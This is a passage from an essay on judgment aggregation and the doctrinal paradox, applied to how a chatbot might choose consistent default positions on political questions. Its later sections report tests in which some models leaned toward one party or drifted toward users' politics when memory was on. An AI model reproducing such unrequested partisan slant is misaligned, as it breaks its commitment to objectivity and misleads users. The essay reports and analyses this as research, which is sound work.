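The psychologist Bonnefon, in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, asked 1,092 people to read about seven managers deciding whether an employee fitted a post that required someone young and trilingual. Four of the managers thought the employee was young, four thought the employee was trilingual, and only two thought the employee was both. Participants then rated which of the two ways of voting they agreed with more.

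Between 35% and 52% of participants preferred separate votes on the criteria, depending on the version of the story. Support for separate votes was lowest when nobody wanted the post and higher when the post was desirable, so people leaned towards whichever procedure was better for the employee. Support was also somewhat higher when the two criteria rarely go together, as with youth and long management experience. Simplicity had the strongest influence. Most people found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

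A second study suggests that these preferences are not very firm. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed 260 people the same pattern of votes twice. In the first version, the evaluators judged whether an employee was competent and whether the employee was motivated, and 61% of participants followed the separate votes and concluded that the employee was both. In the second version, the evaluators judged whether the employee was "incompetent" and "unmotivated", and 45% followed the separate votes. When another 244 people considered whether an employee was competent *or* motivated, 57% followed the vote on the whole statement with the positive wording and 44% with the negative wording. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may have affected the results, though Bonnefon thinks this unlikely.

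*The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (Bonnefon, 2011) suggests that people pick the procedure less likely to lead to the mistake they fear most, which is close to what List recommends. The article also reports that many participants in pilot studies seemed unable to apply the premise-based procedure correctly, even when told to.

People may prefer voting on reasons once they have tried it. Bonnefon cites a 1983 study by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington, in which juries that discussed the facts first worked more carefully and were more satisfied than juries that started from the verdict. In a 1991 experiment by Kameda, members of mock juries who settled the facts first were happier with the decision even when they disagreed with it. But these jurors talked to one another in small groups, which people answering a survey of an electorate don't do.

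None of the experiments concerned a political issue or a chatbot, and participants in Bonnefon's own studies judged other people's votes without casting any. Still, the experiments point to a problem for a company that hopes to let the public choose the procedure. The company would have to describe the issue either as banning petrol cars or as keeping them, and the wording might determine which procedure people chose.

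## Can the model take the consistent set of positions closest to what people think?

Pettit's suggestion that a group revise one of its reasons works in the car-ban city, but a company with hundreds of issues needs a rule for deciding which positions to revise. A *distance-based rule* selects the consistent set of positions that differs least from the voters' own judgment sets.

The usual measure of distance, *d*(*J*, *K*), is the number of propositions on which two judgment sets *J* and *K* differ, counting a proposition and its negation as one. Computer scientists call it the *Hamming distance*. If the voters' sets are *J*₁, …, *J*ₙ, the group adopts the complete and consistent set *J* that minimises

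*d*(*J*, *J*₁) + *d*(*J*, *J*₂) + … + *d*(*J*, *J*ₙ).

Only four sets of positions on the car ban are complete and consistent.

| The model accepts | Distance from bloc A (20%) | From bloc B (45%) | From bloc C (35%) | Average per voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, enough reason and the ban | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Serious harm only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Enough reason only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.3 |
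| None of the three | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The second set has the smallest average distance, so the model adopts bloc B's views.

The contradictory majority positions have an average distance of 1.0, which is lower than that of any consistent set. Reversing a majority adds its lead to that distance. The vote on "enough reason" was 55% to 45%, so reversing it adds 0.1, compared with 0.3 for the vote on the harm and 0.6 for the vote on the ban. The rule therefore reverses the vote on "enough reason", because that restores consistency with the smallest increase in distance.

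| Method | Serious harm | Enough reason | Ban | Majority overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue majority | Yes | Yes | No | None, but contradictory |
| Premise-based procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes | 80% on the ban |
| Conclusion-based procedure | No position | No position | No | None, but gives no reasons |
| Distance-based rule | Yes | No | No | 55% on "enough reason" |

The distance-based rule also avoids the grants that no voter wanted. It again selects bloc B's views on that longer agenda, at an average distance of 1.3, compared with 2.8 for the premise-based procedure's positions. If the majority positions are already consistent, the rule keeps them.

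### From databases to electorates

Computer scientists developed the method to combine conflicting databases, sensor readings and expert opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces the standard version to Konieczny and Pino Pérez, who from 1998 set out conditions for merging several sources into one consistent whole. Their method picks the result closest to the sources from those that satisfy a list of *integrity constraints*. In 2006, Pigozzi applied it to judgment aggregation, with the legal rule in the contract case as the constraint. Miller and Osherson generalised it in 2009 to other measures of distance. For rankings, the same idea is older and is called the Kemeny rule, after a 1959 article.

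The method handles imperfect survey answers well because it comes from belief merging, which doesn't require each source to satisfy the constraints. If a respondent's answers contradict each other, the model can't adopt them as its own set, but they still count towards the distances. If a respondent skips a question, the method fills the gap in whichever way brings their answers closest to the set under consideration, then measures the distance.

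*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) lists at least five names for the basic rule, including "median rule" and "prototype", and classes it as a rule that depends only on how many voters accept each proposition. A company could therefore run it on ordinary poll results, even if different people had answered different questions. But the rule also gives the same result for the car-ban city and the city with the same totals but mostly inconsistent voters. That result is consistent because the rule uses all the totals together.

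### Other distances, weights and ties

The Hamming distance may count the same disagreement twice. Blocs A and B differ on whether serious harm is enough reason for a ban, and since they agree about the harm, they must also differ on the ban. Duddy and Piggins argued in 2012 that this is one disagreement, and proposed counting the smallest number of logically coherent steps from one set of positions to the other. By that measure, bloc A is one step from both B and C, and B and C are two steps apart.

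With the new distance, the model now supports the ban, because accepting everything has an average distance of 0.8, slightly less than the 0.9 for bloc B's views. On this agenda, the new distance is the number of reasons on which two people differ, so the rule is equivalent to the premise-based procedure. The objection about double counting is reasonable, but accepting it here means giving no weight to the 80% vote against the ban.

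A company can also give propositions different weights. Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, describe the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures as opposite extremes of such weighting. In the car-ban city, if the two reasons have equal weight, the model supports the ban only when each reason counts more than six times as much as the ban. The choice of weights therefore matters less here than the choice between the two procedures did. But the company still has to choose weights, and Nehring and Pivato think equal weights are strongly justified only when the issues are highly symmetrical, as in rankings.

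Quantities raise the same problem. To find the closest consistent estimates of productivity, employment and GDP, someone must decide how many billion euros of GDP count as much as a million workers.

The rule can produce ties. With one judge of each type, as in the contract case, the three judges' sets are equally close. An exact tie is unlikely in a large electorate, but the two countries that pooled their votes on the car ban would produce one, because each reason would have 60% support. The company would have to decide which country's explanation for opposing the ban to adopt. When sets are nearly tied, a small shift in opinion can change the result. If slightly more than 5% of the car-ban city moved from bloc B to bloc C, the model would still oppose the ban but would reverse its position on both reasons.

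### Protecting the least satisfied voter

Minimising the total distance can leave a few people very dissatisfied. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two friends want to give someone a book and a dinner, and a third wants to give neither. Giving both minimises the total distance, but leaves the third friend at distance 2 and the others at 0. Giving only one present puts everybody at distance 1.

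The *minimax* rule would choose one present, because it minimises the distance of the least satisfied person. It helps much less in the car-ban city, where all three blocs' views tie because each leaves somebody at distance 2. The *leximax* rule breaks such ties by comparing how many people are that far away, and here it selects bloc B's views. Minimax also gives extreme voters a lot of influence. If one resident rejected all three propositions, supporting the ban would leave that person at distance 3, so minimax would rule out the ban however many people wanted it.

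*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) distinguishes this concern for the least satisfied person from a concern for equality, and proves that no rule can always satisfy both. Suppose two voters disagree on two of four propositions, and the only other consistent set of positions differs from each voter's views on three. Adopting one voter's views puts the voters at distances 0 and 2. Adopting the third set puts both at distance 3, which is equal but worse for the less satisfied voter. A rule that minimises the gap between the voters' distances would choose the third set. In the car-ban city, that rule can't choose, because the gap is 2 for every consistent set.

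Equality of this kind seems a poor aim for a chatbot, since it can require positions that hardly anyone accepts. Giving priority to the least satisfied people is more attractive, though it may matter less for a chatbot than for a law, because a user who dislikes the default position can usually ask for another view.

### The case for the median rule

Nehring and Pivato call the basic rule the *median rule* and defend it with a theorem. If voters' possible views are varied enough, as they are on the car-ban agenda, the median rule is the only rule that meets the following three conditions.

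- *Ensemble supermajority efficiency*: the group never adopts a set if another consistent set agrees with at least as many majorities of every size, and with more of some size. This must also hold when several separate problems of the same type are considered together.
- *Reinforcement*: if two groups of voters would each choose the same set, they also choose it when they vote together.
- *Continuity*: a very small group of additional voters cannot overturn a clear result.

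The first condition is enough to settle the car ban. Bloc B's views agree with the majorities of 80% and 65%, bloc C's with those of 80% and 55%, and bloc A's with those of 65% and 55%. Rejecting everything agrees only with the 80% majority. Whatever minimum size of majority we count, bloc B's views agree with at least as many majorities as each alternative does, and for some minimums they agree with more. Nehring and Pivato (2019), in *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, summarise the idea as smaller supermajorities giving way to larger ones. The condition selects a single result only in special cases.

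It doesn't settle, for example, whether to reverse one majority of 60% or two of 56%. The median rule adds up the leads, which are 20 points for the larger majority and 12 for each of the smaller ones. It reverses the larger majority because 20 is less than 24. A rule that gave large majorities extra weight might reverse the other two. The *ranked agenda rule* always keeps the larger majority, because it goes through the positions in order of support and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. This resembles List's method of deciding propositions one at a time, except that the votes set the order. In the car-ban city, it accepts "no ban" first, then serious harm, and gives the same result as the median rule.

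Reinforcement rules out extra weight for large majorities, and how convincing it is depends on what the group wants. Nehring and Pivato distinguish a *compromise*, which accommodates each member's views as well as possible, from a *consensus*, which is what an impartial observer would infer from everybody's opinions. If a set of positions is the best compromise within each of two cities, it should be the best compromise for both together. An observer looking for the truth might reason differently, because if one city is unanimous on a question and the other almost evenly split, the pooled vote is different evidence from either city's vote alone. Nehring and Pivato still think the median rule is a good default for a consensus, arguing that a given change in some people's opinions should count the same way whatever the others believe.

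The argument from compromise is persuasive for a model's default positions on questions of value. On questions of fact, the company should want the model to be right, and a smaller total distance from public opinion is at best indirect evidence that it is.

### Probabilities instead of yes and no

Voters may be unsure. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments*, Ivanovska and Slavkovik (2019) let each source give a probability for every statement and look for ways to turn these probabilities into yes-or-no positions. One way is to combine the probabilities and then accept a statement if its combined probability reaches a threshold. Whoever sets the agenda chooses the thresholds, which can differ between statements.

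The thresholds can bring the contradiction back, even with a single voter. Someone who is 70% sure that the harm is serious and 60% sure that serious harm is enough reason for a ban, and who sees the two as unrelated, should be 42% sure that the city should ban the cars. With a threshold of 50%, this person accepts both reasons but rejects the ban. Ivanovska and Slavkovik suggest that a statement should never have a lower threshold than something that follows from it. That wouldn't help here, because the ban follows only from the two reasons together.

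A company could instead look for the consistent set closest to the probabilities, counting a 70% probability as 0.3 away from "yes" and 0.7 away from "no". For this voter, the closest set supports the ban, at a distance of 1.28, compared with 1.32 for the set that accepts only that the harm is serious. The model would then recommend a ban that the voter thinks is probably wrong.

### Adopting one voter's views

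The model could also take all its positions from one person. The simplest way is to adopt the most popular judgment set, which is bloc B's in the car-ban city. This rule becomes unworkable on a long agenda, where few people agree on everything. It would have selected the blank ballot in Los Angeles in 1990, because that was the most common one.

In *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, Endriss and Grandi propose looking for the most typical voter instead. Their *average-voter rule* adopts the judgment set of the voter with the smallest total distance from everyone else. In the car-ban city, this is again bloc B's set. Their *majority-voter rule* picks the voter closest to the majority positions, even if those are contradictory. Here the blocs tie, because each differs from the majority on exactly one proposition.

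The majority-voter rule ignores the size of the majorities, which leads to a strange result in one of Endriss and Grandi's examples. Of 23 voters, ten accept only the second and third of five propositions, ten accept only the fourth and fifth, two accept only the first, and one accepts all but the first. A majority rejects each proposition. The two voters who accept only the first proposition come closest to rejecting everything, so the rule selects their views, even though 21 of the 23 voters reject that proposition. The average-voter rule selects the views of one of the groups of ten.

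Endriss and Grandi prove that both rules always choose a set whose total distance from the voters is less than twice that of the distance-based rule's choice, unless the latter distance is zero. For the average-voter rule, the reason is fairly simple. Let *J* be the set that the distance-based rule chooses, and *T* its total distance from the *n* voters. The distance between any two voters is at most the distance from one to *J* plus the distance from *J* to the other. Adding this up over all pairs gives at most 2*nT*, so the voters' total distances from the others average at most 2*T*. The average-voter rule chooses the voter with the smallest total, so that total is also at most 2*T*.

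The guarantee is weaker than it may sound. Suppose an agenda has 100 unconnected issues, each with a 60% majority, and people's opinions on them are unrelated. The majority positions differ from the average voter's on 40 issues. The most typical of 1,000 respondents would differ from the average voter on about 45, only an eighth more. But that respondent, and a model that adopted the same positions, would be on the minority side of about 25 issues. Correlated opinions would probably reduce this number, but a company would still find it hard to explain why the model had adopted one respondent's minority views.

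The main advantage of these rules is that they need no list of logical links. If the chosen voter is consistent, so is the model, whatever the links are. Endriss and Grandi note that only rules that always adopt some voter's complete set of positions guarantee this. The guarantee depends on the chosen voter being consistent, however, and the company can't check that without a list of links.

### How votes on one issue change another

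The distance-based rule gives up independence, so the model's position on one proposition can change because people changed their minds about another. Suppose 12% of the car-ban city, all from bloc B, stop believing that the cars do serious harm but still think that serious harm would not be enough reason for a ban. Support for "serious harm" falls from 65% to 53%, and the other totals stay at 55% and 20%. The vote on harm is now the closest, so the rule reverses it instead. The model's position on whether the cars do serious harm changes from yes to no. Its position on whether serious harm would be enough reason for a ban changes from no to yes, although nobody has changed their mind about that.

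Under the new result, the model also denies a health risk that most voters believe in. To prevent this, a company could again fix factual positions from the evidence and let the rule choose the rest. Nehring and Pivato's version allows this, since it can set stricter requirements for the group's positions than for the voters'. If the evidence in the original city shows serious harm, two sets of positions remain, and the rule chooses bloc B's views over the ban by 1.1 to 1.6.

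But bloc C's votes against the ban depend on a factual mistake, and the rule still counts them. Correcting the facts before the vote is therefore better than doing so afterwards.

The distance-based rule can even adopt a policy that every voter opposes. Suppose everyone agrees that the city should build a tram line exactly when five conditions hold. For each condition, the agenda also includes a companion proposition that is true exactly when the condition is. Five equal blocs each reject a different condition and its companion, so they all oppose the tram. If the model accepts every proposition, it differs from each voter on three. If it adopts one bloc's views, it differs from that bloc on none and from each of the other four on four, an average of 3.2. No consistent set has an average below three, so the model supports the tram. The companions cause this result by counting each condition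 twice, so whoever writes the questions can affect the outcome.

### Finding the closest set

With three propositions, a person can compare all the consistent sets by hand. The 107 Swedish issues have about 1.6 × 10³² possible combinations of answers, too many for any computer to check one by one. Some methods can avoid checking most of them, but no known method is fast in every case.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) shows that quota rules and the premise-based procedure are easy to compute, whereas computing the distance-based rule is among the hardest problems in a class called Θ₂ᵖ. A computer can find the smallest possible total distance by repeatedly asking whether any consistent set has a total distance of at most some number *K*, halving the range of possible values each time. This question is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and it can be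 as hard as any problem in that class. With 300 propositions and 1,000 voters, the total distance is at most 300,000, so about 19 questions are enough, but each may be very hard to answer. *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) analyses how hard the most important rules in the field are to compute.

These results describe the worst case. The number of voters matters little, because the rule needs only the totals, but the links between propositions matter much more. If the agenda divides into groups of propositions with no links between them, a company can find the closest set for each group separately, because the distances add up. A hundred separate groups of three propositions would be trivial to solve. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (2018) studies which restrictions on how people may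 express the links make the computation manageable.

Practical programs use *satisfiability solvers*, general software for finding answers that meet a list of logical conditions. For the car ban, the program would treat the link between the ban and its two reasons as unbreakable and set a penalty of 60 for reversing the majority on the ban, 30 for the harm and 10 for "enough reason". It would then look for the consistent set of positions with the smallest total penalty. *SAT-based Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2023) applied such solvers to a range of rules and found that they could handle significantly larger problems than earlier programs. A guide to voting experiments reports that one of the paper's tests used 1,000 voters ranking between 5 and 100 candidates. Ranking 100 candidates involves 4,950 yes-or-no comparisons, far more than the number of issues in a political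 questionnaire. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2024) again reports large improvements for all the rules it considers.

Computation is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for an agenda of a few hundred political issues, especially since a company would need to run the rule only when it updated its model.

### Who writes down the links?

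The programs need a complete list of the logical links before they can start. For rankings this is easy, because every link follows from the single rule that there can be no cycles. Political statements have no such rule, so people have to find the links. The 107 Swedish issues contain 5,671 pairs and 198,485 groups of three, and some contradictions involve four or five statements.

Many statements are also too vague for anyone to say whether they conflict, as with the Swedish proposals to invest more in defence and to lower taxes. Others, such as the two on legal gender, fit together oddly without contradicting each other. If a company allowed such combinations, users might still find the model incoherent, but ruling them out would force the model to reject something that voters could reasonably want.

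A single link can decide the model's position on a major policy. Take the poll in which 60% wanted lower taxes, 65% wanted higher spending and 70% wanted no new borrowing. If the list includes a link ruling out all three together, the distance-based rule reverses the closest vote and the model opposes lower taxes. If the list leaves this link out, the model supports all three. Whether the three really conflict depends partly on whether economic growth would make up the lost revenue, which people on different sides of politics dispute.

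In Ivanovska and Slavkovik's method, whoever sets the agenda also writes these links. Dietrich and List show how to represent disagreement about a link by adding it as another question. Each voter's answers then have to be consistent with the link only if that voter accepts it. This is fairer to people who reject the company's economic assumptions, but it lets the rule reject the link to keep the policies. Suppose 58% of voters agree that lower taxes and higher spending would require new borrowing. That is now the closest of the four votes, so the rule reverses it. The model would tell users that the state can tax less, spend more and borrow nothing extra, because denying the link contradicts fewer voters than giving up any of the three policies.

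## Can the model avoid contradiction by staying silent or giving several views?

A list of links helps a company decide which majority to overrule, but a company that would rather not overrule any can let the model take positions only where public support is strong. Under a *quota rule*, the model accepts a proposition only if more than a fixed share of voters support it. When that share is above one half, both sides of a question can fall short, leaving the model with no position.

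Contradictions are impossible if the quota is at least (*k* − 1)/*k* for every minimal inconsistent set, where *k* is the size of the set. The largest such set in the car-ban example has three members, so the quota is two thirds. Only "no ban" passes, with 80% support. The model therefore opposes the ban and takes no position on the two reasons, which have 65% and 55% support. The conclusion-based procedure gave the same result.

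If the company uses one quota for the whole agenda, the size of the largest contradictory set determines the quota for every question. If the company adds the five propositions about tax, defence, cuts, borrowing and growth that cannot all be true, the quota rises to 80%. Support for "no ban" is exactly 80%, which doesn't exceed the quota, so adding propositions about the budget stops the model from giving a view on petrol cars.

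Quotas can also differ between propositions. Dietrich and List show that the results are always consistent if the quotas for the members of each minimal inconsistent set add up to at least *k* − 1, or 200% for a set of three. For either answer, the company could require 55% on the harm, 70% on "enough reason" and 75% on the ban. In the car-ban city, the model would then say that the harm is serious and that the city should not ban the cars.

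A company that wants to decide each proposition separately has no better formula than a quota rule. Dietrich and List prove that only quota rules can decide propositions separately for every combination of consistent voters, treat voters equally, never drop a proposition because it gained a supporter, and give every proposition some chance of winning and of losing. But a quota rule that also answers every question can require absurd thresholds. In one of their examples, a government considers whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether it should act against the country if it does, and whether it should act. The only quota rule that always gives a complete and consistent answer accepts the claim about the weapons only if every member does, but accepts either of the other two propositions if even one member does.

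### Conclusions the model leaves out

Even if a model doesn't state a conclusion, the reasons it gives can commit it to that conclusion. In another city, the three blocs have the same opinions as before but different sizes.

| | Share of voters | Serious harm | Enough reason | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 46% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | 27% | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | 27% | No | Yes | No |
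| Support | | 73% | 73% | 46% |
| Position with a two-thirds quota | | Yes | Yes | None |

The model is consistent if it accepts both reasons and takes no position on the ban. But if a user asks whether the two reasons together require a ban, the model must answer yes to be honest, and it has then supported a ban that 54% of voters oppose. The distance-based rule would also support the ban here, because the vote on the ban is the closest of the three, but under that rule the model's support would be explicit.

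The mixed quotas in the original city leave a similar gap. If the harm is serious and the city should not ban the cars, then serious harm is not enough reason for a ban. The model's answers leave out this conclusion, which 55% of voters reject.

To close these gaps, the company could require the model to accept whatever follows from its positions, a condition List and Pettit called deductive closure. Dietrich and List prove that if a minimal inconsistent set has three or more members, the only single quota that guarantees this is unanimity. A quota of 90%, for example, can fail. If 6% of voters deny only that the harm is serious, and another 6% deny only that serious harm is enough reason for a ban, both reasons pass with 94% support, but only the other 88% support the ban, so it doesn't pass. Any quota below 100% fails in the same way when the two groups of doubters are the right size.

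Critics of the impossibility theorems have called it unnatural to require completeness, a position on every issue, since neither people nor groups need a view on everything. In *A representation theorem for voting with logical consequences*, Gärdenfors (2006) found that dropping this requirement does not help much if the group must still accept the consequences of its positions. Under fairly natural conditions, including a version of independence, the only rules left are oligarchies. Dietrich and List and, separately, Dokow and Holzman reach similar results for a wider range of agendas.

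The earlier argument about oligarchies on the car-ban agenda explains this, because it doesn't depend on the group answering every question. It again leads to one smallest group, the oligarchs, whose agreement is both necessary and sufficient. When the model had to answer every question, a single oligarch's objection produced a "no", but now it can produce silence instead.

If the rule treats voters equally, the oligarchy is the whole electorate, and one dissenter can silence the model on any question. A company could instead make the model withdraw its reasons whenever they imply a conclusion with too little support. In the second city, the model would then say nothing about the fumes or the ban. But this gives up independence again, because what the model may say about health now depends on opinions about the ban.

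### What companies and governments mean by neutrality

Companies' published neutrality policies don't depend on a vote. OpenAI lets its model adjust its tone or style from context, but objectivity is one of the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided speech, but the model should not drift towards the user's politics without being asked. OpenAI also promises never to use its own standing instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately make the model less objective.

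Objectivity is a reasonable aim when asking whether petrol fumes do serious harm. It helps less in deciding whether serious harm justifies a ban, because people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about that.

Anthropic tests its models for "even-handedness" by giving them matching requests from opposite political sides and comparing the answers. This standard applies to questions of value as well as fact, but a model can treat two requests alike without having a view on which side is right.

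The July 2025 US federal order on AI that the government buys also uses the word neutrality. Under the order, developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A default taken from a public vote seems to be a deliberate judgment of this kind, so a company selling such a model to the government would at least have to disclose the default.

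States can also pressure AI companies. The New Republic reported that, in the same month as the order, Missouri's attorney general sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. A company that receives such a letter has a reason to make its model decline the question.

Training may also make a model noncommittal even without a policy that it should be. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that learning a single score from many people's comparisons of answers favours broadly acceptable ones, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones.

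A model that took no positions would avoid the paradox, because it would have nothing to contradict, but it also couldn't say that the earth is round. Any workable form of neutrality requires deciding which questions the model takes a position on.

### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a definition that a company can test with a survey. The company shows an answer to a controversial question to people on each side and asks whether it fairly includes their perspective, among others. Among answers that all sides approve of at the same rate, the best is the one with the highest rate. Stray calls this *maximum equal approval*.

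Suppose a company has three draft answers on the car ban. Among supporters of the ban, 70% approve of the first, 15% of the second and 55% of the third. Among opponents, the figures are 20%, 75% and 55%. The third answer wins. It would win even if supporters were a small minority, because the definition depends only on approval rates within each side.

Stray rejects two standards simpler than maximum equal approval. The first is that a model should not persuade anybody. A company could train a model until talking to it had no effect on how people vote, but that model would work against any change in people's views, even one justified by good evidence, and might hide facts to prevent it. The second standard is objectivity, which Stray rejects because an answer can mislead people through its choice or framing of true facts. Maximum equal approval permits persuasion as long as both sides think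 the presentation was fair.

On very divisive questions, even the best answer may have a low approval rate. Stray suggests, for example, that the best answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. People who feel strongly about an issue tend to see balanced coverage as biased against them.

Maximum equal approval avoids contradictory positions because the winning answer usually describes several views and endorses none. But Stray accepts that the answer should include only significant positions, roughly those that many people hold or that matter to many people. If the company judges significance by the number of people who hold a view, it is using a quota rule again. When it leaves out views held by less than a share *c* of the public, the model presents one side as settled whenever that side's support exceeds 1 − *c*. To rule out contradictions, *c*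 can be at most 1/*k*, which is one third for the car ban.

The gap in the second city also reappears. With a cutoff of 30%, the model would leave out the 27% who doubt each reason. It would tell users that the cars do serious harm and that serious harm justifies a ban, but present the ban itself as disputed.

### Do models stay neutral?

Several tests in 2026 of whether models keep out of politics gave very different results. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports that in a Washington Post test, OpenAI's model gave one-sided, left-leaning answers 80% of the time, while Google's Gemini mostly presented both sides. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, Jewish World Review reported. In the Swedish writing tests, ChatGPT had been the most balanced of the six models, so the choice of questions and wording affects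 the results.

Readers' own judgments are closer to what Stray has in mind. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. The participants rated slant, not whether an answer fairly included their side, so the study doesn't measure equal approval directly.

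For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, in the last days before the November midterms. Each participant sent the same questions from their own account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and whom to vote for. Two AI models from different companies, which were not told which answers had used memory, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

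The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for, both with memory on. But memory moved the answers towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the shift comes from differences in emphasis. The results are preliminary and the average effect is very small, though individual answers can shift much more. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on the answer recommended the Democrat and was rated −3.

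This is the kind of quiet drift that OpenAI says its objectivity default should prevent, since the users had not asked for a partisan answer. OpenAI points out that the Model Spec covers the model and not the whole product, and that memory is a product feature, but users only see the two combined.

On October 21, 2026, Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 congressional and governors' races. To keep the models from staying silent, it told them to name one candidate and not to "list both sides without deciding". It used the interface for software developers, with web search on, and asked each model each question three times. The following counts come from Convovo's public data, as reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026).

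| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Chose the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other answers | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When GPT and Grok chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. Local voters' party leanings seem to have made little difference. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), TechCrunch reported that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

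OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and that the test did not show what people see when they use it. The company noted that the test used the developer interface and a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell users how to vote. Convovo also found that the consumer apps refused to answer the question. Parikh later got them to answer with simple prompts, and the apps' choices largely matched the earlier ones.

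OpenAI is right that most users would never see these answers. The answers still count as default positions because the prompt required the models to choose but didn't specify whom. They also matter for software that other companies build on these models.

It is less clear where the leanings come from. A follow-up turned search off and added the candidates' names to the prompt. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in only 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for. But because the follow-up made both changes at once, it did not isolate the effect of search. Grok's requests also contained about 1,240 tokens (short pieces of text) of extra input that the researchers could not read or remove.

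Parikh thinks the leanings could matter in less direct conversations, such as when a user asks which issues are most important or which candidate has the better policy on one of them. A model that answers those questions but declines to name a candidate is much like the model that accepts both reasons for the car ban but has no view on the ban.

### Several views instead of one

Instead of staying silent, a model can describe several views and say who holds them. In the original car-ban city, it could describe the views of all three blocs and give the size of each. Each view is consistent, and together they explain why most people oppose the ban even though a majority accepts each reason for it. Listing only the two sides of each question would not explain this.

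Giving several views works well for three blocs. It is harder on a long agenda, because few people share a complete set of opinions. In Los Angeles, the 57 most common ballots covered less than a fifth of voters. The company therefore has to select which views to give. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, describes research that aims to find a small set of statements that represents different groups, including minorities, without requiring any one statement to suit everybody.

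*The Condorcet set* suggests another way of choosing. A consistent set of positions belongs to the Condorcet set if deciding the propositions one at a time by majority, in some order, would produce it. For the car-ban city, its members are the views of the three blocs, as the different orders in List's method showed. Accepting none of the three propositions is also consistent, but no order produces it. A company could avoid choosing the order itself by offering every member of the set. But with 30 unconnected groups of issues, each with three such views, the set would have 3³⁰ members, or about 206 trillion, so the model would have to present each group separately.

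The company could also give each user the views of one bloc as defaults, chosen at random in proportion to the blocs' sizes. Then 65% of users would hear that the cars do serious harm, 55% that serious harm is enough reason for a ban, and 20% that the city should ban them. The answers would match public opinion on all three questions, and no user would get contradictory answers. But two neighbours could get opposite answers purely by chance. That might be tolerable on whether to ban the cars (*r*), but it is hard to defend on whether they pose a serious health risk (*p*).

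With personalisation, the model chooses a view based on what it knows about the user instead of at random. According to Jewish World Review, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make the default as neutral as possible, but that personalisation was the solution because people disagree about what is neutral. A model that adopts one user's views has no votes to combine, so the paradox cannot arise, but the model will repeat any contradictions in that user's opinions.

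The paradox can return if the model guesses a user's views. Suppose it knows only that the user supports a certain party, and assumes they share the majority view among that party's supporters on each issue. If those supporters divide like the car-ban blocs, the user gets a contradictory set of positions that perhaps no supporter of the party holds. Personalisation also can't help when several people need one answer, such as when a city council asks a model to draft its transport policy. And it is a poor way to answer factual questions, since whether the fumes do serious harm doesn't depend on who is asking.

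### One statement that everyone can accept

The *Habermas Machine*, which Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, uses language models to write a single statement for a group that disagrees. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate. Participants first write their opinions on a question. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting method called the Schulze rule picks a winner from these predicted rankings. The machine repeats this process until it has four winning statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze rule picks one. The participants then criticise that statement, and the machine drafts new versions that take the criticism into account.

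In the experiments, participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The statements also gave some weight to minority opinions.

Chooi and colleagues object that this was true only on average and that the voting rule doesn't guarantee it. The Schulze rule picks any statement that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, however much a minority dislikes it. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it.

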